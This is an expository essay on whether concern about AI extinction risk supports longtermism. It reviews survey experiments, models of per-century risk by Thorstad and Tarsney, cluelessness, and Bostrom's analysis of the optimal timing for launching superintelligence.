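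Another objection, from Müller and Spielkamp, is that longtermists' calculations are falsely precise and hide how little anyone knows about the future. They add that longtermists cannot treat present harms, including violations of rights, as comparably important without giving up their method, because the number of future lives outweighs everything else. That is roughly true of strong longtermism, but not of everyone who does calculations about AI risk, since Shulman and Thornley left future generations out of theirs.

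They also argue that relying on numbers favours whatever is easy to count. Expected-value calculations can include deaths but not dignity or justice, so a method that looks neutral ends up favouring utilitarians. This is probably their best point, and it applies to Greaves and MacAskill's table of lives saved per $100. But rights also give people grounds to object to extinction risk, for example that AI companies are risking people's lives without their consent.

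The last objection accepts the longtermists' own aims. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which would make countries less able to cooperate and so less able to deal with existential threats. Müller and Spielkamp think that this route to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI, and that longtermists neglect it because long causal chains are hard to model. They admit this needs empirical research. If they are right, longtermists should fund some of the same work as AlgorithmWatch, though for different reasons.

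### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics have claimed that talk of AI extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one expert described how this distraction might happen. The expert said that vivid stories by authors such as Bostrom make AGI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean AGI is where the greatest risk lies.

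In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. Their three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

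The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, participants who read them rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. The main result in the critics' favour came from the second experiment, where ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points.

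Participants in that third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Extinction was not their main worry in 2024, but that was more than two years before Coxon's resignation brought the subject to a much wider public.

Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that worrying more about one thing means worrying less about another. But critics like Müller and Spielkamp are mostly concerned with institutions, whose time and money are limited. A senator could care as much as ever about biased hiring software and still spend the whole hearing on superintelligence. An online survey using five headlines can't test whether that happens.

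Müller and Spielkamp's evidence about institutions is thin. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, and job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had fewer research openings in "societal impacts". They don't show that the money or the jobs would otherwise have gone to work on accountability. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, also still funds help for the poor, and committed about three times the $336 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 alone. To show that concern about extinction distracts from other harms, someone would have to find regulators or funders who took up extinction and then did less about discrimination or surveillance than similar bodies that hadn't taken it up.

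### How bad the public thinks extinction is

If people worried about extinction mainly because of the lives that would never happen, they should think it much worse than a disaster that kills most of humanity. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a version of Parfit's comparison. Participants considered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first difference (between no catastrophe and 80% dying) or the second (between 80% and everyone dying) was greater. Schubert and colleagues say that people who chose the second find extinction "uniquely bad".

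Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them. Some participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and others read that this future would be better than today "in every conceivable way". The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad in samples of 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students.

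| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| People die, but survival would lead to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without prompting, only about one in five adults judged as Parfit did. Parfit's own version, in which 99% die, makes his judgment even harder to accept, because the first difference is 99 times as large as the second in number of deaths, rather than four times as large, as it is here.

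In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and the average rating for how strongly it needed to be prevented was 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Respondents also leaned towards thinking this work more important to fund than education, health care or social security (an average of 5.4, where 4 meant equally important). They didn't have to give anything up to answer this way, and actual spending on asteroids suggests that governments, at least, don't behave like this. But when Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average was 4.5, close to neutral. So these people wanted to prevent extinction without much enthusiasm for the moral premise that makes the 10¹⁴ future lives count.

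The two attitudes were only weakly related. People who thought an extra happy person improves the world were somewhat more likely to call extinction bad, with a correlation of 0.22. In a simple linear model, a correlation that size accounts for about 5% of the variation. Calling extinction bad was more strongly correlated with expecting a good future, at 0.51.

The utopia result counts against the view that most people don't care about the far future. Schubert and colleagues described a long and happy future to participants without giving them a moral argument, and the share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly tripled. That fits Michael Wiebe's guess that people who aren't longtermists usually doubt the facts rather than object to the ethics. The result isn't conclusive, because the description strongly suggests the answer. It also told participants that extinction would destroy all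 human knowledge and culture forever, so some may have been moved by Frick's reason, the value of humanity itself, rather than by the number of happy lives.

### Which messages people like

Alexander assumed that the public would respond better to the risk of dying than to the interests of distant generations. MacAskill disagreed in his comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, citing tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which the educated general public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. Among the terms tested for the danger, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". When participants rated how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last.

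One of the three most popular messages used the Covid-19 pandemic to argue for preparing for other threats to humanity's long-term future. Another warned that the odds of one's children or grandchildren facing some catastrophe are uncomfortably high. The third was about ensuring a good future for "the children of their children". MacAskill took the results as encouraging for longtermism. But the last two messages concern only the next few generations, and a committed neartermist could endorse either. Their popularity doesn't show that people would respond well to appeals on behalf of those living tens of thousands of years from now.

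These tests date from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT, and AI would probably not rank last today. They also measure which messages people like, and that is weak evidence of what their beliefs depend on, since a person can like a message about grandchildren and still fear AI for her own sake.

### What a correlation can establish

Schubert and colleagues also questioned 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk. Their average age was about 30, and 14% were women. Unlike the general public, they consistently found extinction uniquely bad, even without the description of utopia. So among people who work on these risks, concern about extinction does go with a longtermist view of how bad it would be, much as Sanjay observed.

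That doesn't show that either belief depends on the other, because these people chose to join the group. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, a fifth are longtermists, a fifth fear AI, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Then 400 people hold both beliefs, 1,600 hold only the first, 1,600 hold only the second, and 6,400 hold neither. Suppose also that a movement attracts half of those who hold both, because it constantly discusses both, along with 5% of those who hold just one and 2% of the rest. Then 71% of its longtermist members will fear AI, compared with 38% of its other members. A survey of the movement would find a strong association between the beliefs that doesn't exist in the wider population.

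Recruitment can also produce the opposite pattern. If the movement instead attracted 10% of everyone who held at least one of the beliefs and 1% of everyone else, only 20% of its longtermists would fear AI, compared with 71% of its other members. A survey of effective altruists that asks about both longtermism and AI can therefore count how many neartermists rank AI first, which would answer Sanjay's literal question, but it can't show why there are so few.

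A survey of a random sample of the public would avoid the recruitment problem, but any correlation it found could still have several explanations. Ardenlk's argument that a high AI risk is evidence for longtermism predicts a correlation, and so does the critics' account that people absorb both ideas from the same books and friends. Even a strong correlation could not show that one belief logically requires the other.

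An experiment could test Ardenlk's explanation against the critics'. Researchers could give half of a random sample good evidence that AI is dangerous, without mentioning future generations, and later ask everyone whether protecting the far future should be a priority. If Ardenlk is right, those who saw the evidence should agree more often than the others, and the difference should be largest among people who previously doubted that anyone could affect the far future.

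## Whether a high risk makes the far future easier to influence

Ardenlk's argument for longtermism assumes that a high extinction risk, especially one from a single source in the near future, is easier to reduce. It also assumes that reducing the risk would do a lot of good for the far future. Thorstad has argued that if the risk is high in every century, reducing it does much less good than longtermists suppose.

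### Size, removability and worth

The expected benefit of an effort to prevent extinction is the product of three quantities. The *size* of the risk is the probability of extinction without the effort. Its *removability* is the share of that probability that the effort eliminates. The *worth* of survival is the value of everything that happens if humanity survives. If the risk is 10%, the effort eliminates a hundredth of it, and survival is worth 10¹⁴ lives, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.01 × 10¹⁴, or 100 billion lives.

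A person's p(doom) is an estimate only of how large the risk is. A large risk leaves more room for reduction, but it may be one that nobody can affect. For example, the Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable one day, and a grant made this year would not affect that.

Suppose Anna puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and Ben puts it at 99%. If a safety programme halves the probability of extinction, that is a fall of 5 percentage points on Anna's view and 49.5 on Ben's. If the programme instead halves the *odds* of extinction, Anna's odds go from 1:9 to 1:18, and her probability falls by 4.7 points to 5.3%. Ben's odds go from 99:1 to 49.5:1, and his probability falls by about one point to 98%. So Ben should expect the programme to reduce the risk by about ten times as many points as Anna expects on the first assumption, and by about a fifth as many on the second. Halving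 the odds lowers the probability most when extinction is neither very likely nor very unlikely, and at a risk of 50% it would lower it by about 17 points.

The better assumption depends on why Ben is so pessimistic. If he thinks no known method comes close to aligning a superintelligence, one more promising method probably won't change much. If he thinks companies will build superintelligence because no government will stop them, a treaty could remove most of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a view like the second, and want governments to agree on a ban.

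The number of sources of risk also matters, as Ardenlk suggested. Suppose two unrelated dangers each have a 90% chance of killing everyone, so humanity has a 1% chance of surviving both. Eliminating one of them would raise the chance of survival only to 10%. If the whole 99% risk came from a single danger, eliminating it would raise the chance of survival to 100%.

Some safety work might even make things worse. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that postponing an AI failure gives AI more time to become powerful, so the failure does more damage when it comes. It adds that whatever limits the effectiveness of safety mechanisms also limits people's ability to reduce the damage. This worry is serious for someone who thinks a failure is inevitable, but much less so for Anna, who thinks humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction. And if an early failure would kill everyone, a later one could hardly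 be worse for the people it killed.

### A high risk in every century

In *High risk, low reward*, published in 2023, Thorstad takes removability as given and asks how much survival is worth. He begins with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity has a probability of 1 − r of surviving one century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

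v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 999 centuries like this one if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only four if the risk is 20%.

Suppose someone can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect any later risk. Take r = 20% and f = 10%.

1. The risk this century falls from 20% to 18%, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, or 2 percentage points.
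2. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century, v, plus the value of the future after it, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, or 5v.
3. The expected gain is therefore f × r × v/r, which is f × v. In this case it is 2% of 5v, or 0.1v.

A higher risk gives people more risk to remove, but it also shortens the future they are protecting by the same factor, so r cancels out. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth the same as halving a risk of 2%. But a reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% a century and 0.05v when it is 20%.

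Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If each century is better than the last, so that the hundredth from now is worth 100 times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v, where v is the value of this century. Even if the hundredth century is worth 10,000 times as much, the cut is worth only 4.5v, compared with almost 50,000v if the risk is 0.2%. He also supposes that one action could cut the risk by a tenth in every century forever, which would be worth five ninths of v if the risk is 20%.

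These results conflict with Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the number of future lives, 10¹⁴. That is 10,000 centuries of ten billion lives each, which implies an average extinction risk of about 0.01% a century. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, surviving this century would be worth 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, 1/2,000 as many. Their most cautious figure for AI would then fall from 100 lives per $100 to 0.05, only twice the figure for bednets.

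That calculation keeps their assumption that the risk from AI is 0.1%. If AI accounted for all of the 20% risk, and $1 billion still removed 1% of it, $100 would save 10 lives. If the money removed much less, as Jones's baseline implies, $100 would save about 0.01 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. So Thorstad's model doesn't rule out AI safety as the best use of money, but the answer depends on how much of the risk money can remove, which is the quantity with the least evidence behind it. At a 20% risk, four fifths of the benefit would come after this century, so a donor could still have longtermist reasons to fund the work, though these would mostly concern the next few hundred years.

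A high estimate of AI risk still matters in this model because it raises AI's share of the total risk. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for 10 percentage points of a total risk of about 17%. If those risks recurred every century, removing 1% of the AI risk would be worth 0.006v. If the AI risk were 1% and the other risks stayed the same, the same proportional reduction would be worth about 0.0013v. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is therefore right to suggest that doubts about AI danger may also weaken the case for longtermism. But on these figures, an AI risk one-tenth as high reduces the benefit less than fivefold, because a lower total risk also means a longer expected future to protect.

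### A danger that passes

All of this assumes that the risk stays the same forever. Many people who think the present risk is high also think humanity is in a "time of perils", an idea associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself before it has learned to control that power, but the risk will become very low if humanity survives this period.

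Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after that. The future beyond this century is then worth 9,999v, so surviving the century is worth 10,000v in all. The same 2-point reduction is now worth 200v, 2,000 times as much as before.

The general formula in *High risk, low reward* gives the same result for a dangerous period of one century. The paper's table starts at two centuries, where the gain is 160v. The table below adds the one-century case. It shows the gain, in multiples of v, from cutting this century's risk by 10% if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period.

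| Later risk per century | 1 century of danger | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(A sentence in the paper's penultimate draft gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the paper's own table both give 16v.)

The gain from reducing the risk is large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day while they are in danger. One is in danger for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense for her to spend a lot on safety. The other is in danger for a whole year. She will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

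The later risk doesn't have to be zero. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* describes how even a tiny risk accumulates. If the chance of extinction is 0.001% per thousand years, humanity has less than a 0.005% chance of lasting a billion years. Even so, it would last 100 million years on average, which would mean 10¹⁶ lives at ten billion lives a century.

How long the danger lasts also determines whether a higher risk helps the case for longtermism. If the danger lasts only this century, the gain from removing a given share of the risk rises in proportion to the risk, as Ardenlk's argument requires. If it lasts longer, a higher risk also makes humanity more likely to go extinct in a later dangerous century. If the danger lasts N centuries and the future after it is much safer, the gain is greatest when the risk is about 1/N per century, which is 50% for two centuries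 and 10% for ten.

Ben's case for reducing the risk therefore depends more on the danger being short than Anna's does. If the danger lasts one century and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 100v at Anna's 10% and 990v at Ben's 99%. If the same danger recurs next century, the value falls to 90v for Anna and 10v for Ben.

### Whether the danger will pass

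Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall. Pessimists think it is high because new technologies are so destructive, and later technologies will probably be more powerful, so by the pessimists' own reasoning we might expect the risk to rise. It has to fall by a factor of 2,000 to get from 20% to 0.01%, and Thorstad considers three explanations of how that could happen.

The first is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes it will acquire civilisational virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. Uniting all countries under a government that cared about everyone could therefore widen those countries' concern by a factor of 20 at most, well short of what the pessimist needs. A more patient political system would help too, but voters might reject one that was much more patient than they are.

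Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic explanation. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible society moves more and more of its workers and researchers into safety. The risk may rise at first but eventually falls towards zero, as some economists think pollution does. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the risk, while pessimists mostly blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could push them towards it. The result also depends on societies spending the ideal amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others.

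The last explanation is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. Thorstad agrees that this would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 this century. A small colony on Mars probably couldn't resist a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but people probably won't build them for thousands of years.

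A fourth explanation is that AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. Thorstad leaves this aside in a footnote, saying that it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. But it may be the most important of the four explanations for people whose pessimism is mainly about AI.

A forum reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, uses a distinction from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt between *state* risks, which continue for as long as people live with the danger, and *transition* risks, which people face once. Nuclear war is a state risk. The creation of superintelligence may be a transition risk, because if humanity gets through it safely, the danger may not come back. According to the reply, superintelligence may also turn out to be impossible, in which case it would pose no danger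 in any century.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of a catastrophe over time. A 20% risk that recurs every century adds up to 89% over a thousand years, while a 20% risk from a single transition remains 20% if there are no other risks.

Surviving AI is worth far more if AI then reduces other risks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that safe and powerful AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes. If pandemics, wars and unforeseen technologies would otherwise pose a 1% risk of extinction every century, getting safely through the transition would be worth about 100v. If AI lowered that risk to 0.01%, getting through safely would be worth about 10,000v.

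Calling the risk a transition doesn't show that it will end, though. Nuclear weapons also arrived in a single decade, and people have lived with the danger ever since. If anyone with enough computers can build another superintelligence, making the first one safe doesn't ensure that later ones will be. The forum reply concedes that some risk might remain unless a benign AI gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors. An AI with that much power could lock in the values of whoever controlled it, so a longtermist who relies on such an AI to end the danger also has to worry about what MacAskill fears. A permanent ban on superintelligence wouldn't end the danger, because governments would have to keep enforcing it and the other risks would remain.

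The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at only 5% or 10%, but says this is enough to make the longtermist case without relying on tiny probabilities. A commenter who asked why the figure should be 5% and not 0.5% or 50% was told that it was a subjective judgement. But the conclusion doesn't need a very precise figure. A 5% chance of the 200v case is worth 10v, 100 times the 0.1v that Thorstad's simple model gives. Even a 0.05% chance would double the 0.1v.

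A sceptic can answer that people shouldn't give a claim a 5% probability just because they can't rule it out. If the claim is initially implausible and the evidence for it is poor, its probability could be far lower. That is a good objection to an arbitrary 5%, but it would be harder to defend a probability below 0.05% that the danger ends this century and the risk is very low afterwards. Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, wealth and space settlement don't justify that much confidence about AI.

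### Effects that later events cancel

Thorstad measures the future in centuries like this one. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), instead compares two ways a philanthropist could spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would add 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing existential catastrophes would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. For the second option, Tarsney counts only the benefits after those thousand years, and asks how long they would have to last to match the 10,000 years of healthy life.

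The effects of humanity surviving the first thousand years last until an event after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether humanity survived. Tarsney calls this an exogenous nullifying event. A negative one destroys the surviving civilisation. A positive one creates a civilisation where there would otherwise have been none, for example when another intelligent species evolves on Earth or settlers arrive from another star. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant average rate of r per year.

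In his steady-state model, people never leave the solar system and the value of life on Earth stays at today's level, which he puts at 6 billion years of healthy life per year.

1. Tarsney supposes, very cautiously, that all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point. The labour that $1 million buys is about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
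2. Multiplied by 6 billion, this comes to 0.00012 years of healthy life for every year that the effect lasts.
3. To add up to 10,000, the effect has to last about 83 million years on average.
4. So the rate of nullifying events has to be below 0.000000012 a year, or about one in 800,000 per century.

Tarsney considers this threshold extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that. The threshold is much easier to meet in his cubic growth model, in which people start settling other stars in a thousand years and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so a long-lasting effect becomes far more valuable. In this model, preventing catastrophe is better than public health if the rate is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. At one event per 100,000 years,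 preventing catastrophe is about 33,000 times as good as public health, and almost all of the benefit comes within about a million years.

Ord's estimate of today's risk, one in six per century, is about 0.18% a year, which would fail both tests if it continued indefinitely. But as Thornley points out in a summary, Tarsney's constant rate applies only after the first thousand years, so it is compatible with a time of perils before then.

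The result also depends heavily on how much the money lowers the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, half a million times as much as Tarsney assumes. If humanity then survived the rest of the thousand years, the money would produce 60 years of healthy life for every year the effect lasted. The effect would have to last only 167 years to match public health spending, so prevention would do more good if the effect were lost at any rate below 0.006 a year, even if nobody ever left the solar system.

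A high estimate of AI risk can therefore affect Tarsney's comparison in two opposite ways. If $1 million removes the same share of a larger risk, it raises the chance of survival by more, which strengthens the longtermist case. But someone who takes the danger from AI as a sign that powerful technologies will keep threatening humanity should also expect more nullifying events, which weakens that case. The second effect could easily outweigh the first, since an effect's value in the cubic growth model can fall by a factor of 10,000 when r rises tenfold. The expectation of more nullifying events matters much less to someone who thinks AI is a special case.

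### Uncertainty about the rate of later risks

The comparisons so far have used a single value for r, but nobody knows the true value, and averaging over the possibilities favours longtermism. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives the example of the Stern Review, a British report on climate change that assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is one in 22,000 if the risk is 0.1% a year, and 37% if it is 0.01%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%. Averaging the rates first would give 0.4%, which is far too low.

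Tarsney shows that even very small credences can change the result. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that nullifying events happen no more than once in a million years. On his other cautious assumptions, prevention is then at least 47 times as good as public health. If there is also a one in a million chance that each star supports vast numbers of digital minds, prevention is more than 100 billion times as good.

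Tarsney is uneasy about this conclusion because the benefit comes almost entirely from improbable outcomes. On some plausible views, the longtermist option's advantage depends on events whose joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people think it is a mistake to let such a remote possibility determine what to do. On more optimistic assumptions about what money can achieve and how the future will go, a donor might have to ignore probabilities of 10⁻⁸ or higher for public health to come out ahead. Tarsney leaves open whether a probability of that size is too small to act on.

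A high AI risk could weaken this objection, at least for governments. If an international agreement would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it has a one in twenty chance of preventing extinction. Few people would call it fanatical to act on a chance that large. The value of the distant future would still depend on uncertain guesses about r and about space. A single donor with $1 million would still have only a very small chance of preventing extinction, whatever the risk.

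### Cluelessness

Tarsney assumes that people can put an exact probability on each outcome. Some philosophers think we know too little about the long-run effects of our actions to do that, a problem they call cluelessness. In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. The shopper who delays a few strangers faces the simple form. She has no more reason to expect good long-run effects than bad ones, so she can ignore both. In the complex form, a person has real reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and doesn't know how to weigh them against each other.

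A donor who funds AI safety work can face the complex form. A new technique might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make AI more useful and so bring dangerous systems closer. Suppose she can say only that spending $1 billion would do something between lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and raising it by 0.05 points. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the expected result lies anywhere between 100 billion lives saved and 50 billion lost. A larger future would increase both figures, so it wouldn't help her decide.

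In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021), Mogensen examines a rule that lets a person choose any option unless another is better on every set of probabilities she considers reasonable. Under that rule, she may fund AI safety but doesn't have to. Funding bednets raises the same problem, because saving a child's life also affects population, economic growth and politics for centuries. If she counts all the effects of her actions, she may be unable to say that a good malaria charity is better than one that grants wishes to sick children. A neartermist avoids most of this difficulty by giving distant effects little or no weight.

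Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, answer the worry that the far future is too unpredictable to influence by pointing to persistent states, which the world tends to stay in once it enters them. They illustrate this with a golf ball on a windy green. Nobody can predict where the wind will blow the ball next, but if it falls into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is a persistent state, and so, to a lesser extent, is survival.

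Extinction would be permanent, but whether avoiding it now would secure humanity's long-term survival depends on whether the high risk is temporary, as the disputed "time of perils" hypothesis holds. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would survive for only about five more centuries on average.

A high risk also doesn't show whether survival is good. Tarsney notes that civilisation might last a very long time but alternate between good and bad conditions, which would make the expected value of saving it close to zero. He doubts this, because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly. But a person can be clueless without believing that they balance, if she thinks the future could be very good or very bad overall and has no idea how likely each is.

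If AI could kill everyone within ten years, it may be easier to judge whether an action lowers the risk of extinction. Researchers can test their methods on systems much like the ones they are worried about, and they may soon find out whether a safety technique works or a law slows developers down. But these findings don't show whether the next million years would be worth having. Learning of the danger therefore gives someone who is clueless about that a reason to protect people alive today, but no new reason to become a longtermist.

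## Whether concern for living people favours slowing AI or speeding it up

A person who wants to protect people alive today may still want AI developers to hurry. Superintelligence could kill everyone now living, but if it goes well it might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill nearly all of them. In his 2022 comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, William MacAskill warned that people who fear AI only for their own sake might decide that "a digital immortality of bliss" was worth what they saw as a small risk, and become accelerationists. He considered this view common in Silicon Valley. He didn't say how high the risk would have to be for such a person to prefer waiting, but Nick Bostrom, whose "Astronomical Waste" had prioritised safety far above speed, tried to calculate it in 2026.

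### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adopts a person-affecting view and asks which launch date would give existing people the longest and best lives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation might kill her, but without it her heart will eventually fail.

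His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never.

1. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. (Global life expectancy is roughly 73, and the median age is a little over 30.)
2. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.
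3. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The threshold drops to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life.

The 97% figure also gives a year of life in the 35th century the same weight as next year. Bostrom then adds, in turn, a discount rate of 3% a year, the assumption that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and some risk aversion. For risk aversion, he uses a curve from health economics on which a life ten times as long is about five and a half times as valuable. His formulas give the following limits for the choice between now and never.

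| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 72% |
| The same, with risk aversion | 61% |

Discounting makes the largest difference, because it shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33 and the 40 years to 18. A neartermist who discounts the future heavily therefore has less reason to gamble on superintelligence than one who doesn't, unless life afterwards would be so much better that discounting becomes a reason to reach it sooner. Discounting is also one of the main reasons people give for rejecting longtermism.

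### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later. Safety research may lower the risk in the meantime, but some people will die while they wait. Bostrom assumes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If every year of life counts equally, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

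(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen once the risk has fallen to about 19%. At a risk of 50%, waiting another year lowers the risk by about five percentage points, while the people who die that year but would have survived a launch make up only about 1.25% of the population. At a risk of 10%, waiting another year lowers the risk by only one point, while that share rises to about 2.25%, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

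The table shows selected optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column after the third adds one assumption to those in the columns before it.

| Risk today | Share of risk removed each year | Basic model | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good after launch | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
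| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 0% | none | never launch | never launch | never launch |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 93 years | 44 years | 46 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years for the basic model in the last row. A commenter worked out that this is a typo, and the formula does give 31.4.)

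Delays are longest when the risk is very high and research lowers it slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough if research is fast, and waiting achieves nothing if research can't lower the risk. The risks at launch are still large. In the last column, someone who starts at a 50% risk and sees 10% progress a year launches when the risk is about 21%.

On these assumptions, even Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of doom would not necessarily justify a permanent ban on AI. If the risk is 99% and safety research makes 10% progress a year, the best delay is about 16 years. The best delay becomes indefinite only if safety research makes no progress.

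### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once AGI exists, followed by diminishing returns. He reasons that until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their results will carry over. With AGI, they can test the real system before deploying it widely and use it to help with their research.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. The yearly rate then rises to 70% for about four months, before dropping to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. Research therefore removes nearly half of the remaining risk in the first 16 months after AGI arrives, and less than a quarter of what is left in the next five years. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if today's risk is 20%, 16 months if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if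 it is 80%.

Bostrom then supposes that people could also speed up AGI's arrival. At a risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan in the same scenario is to build AGI at once, without the five-year wait, and then pause for 16 months before launching it. At 80%, hurrying is no longer worthwhile. He summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and take their time over deploying it.

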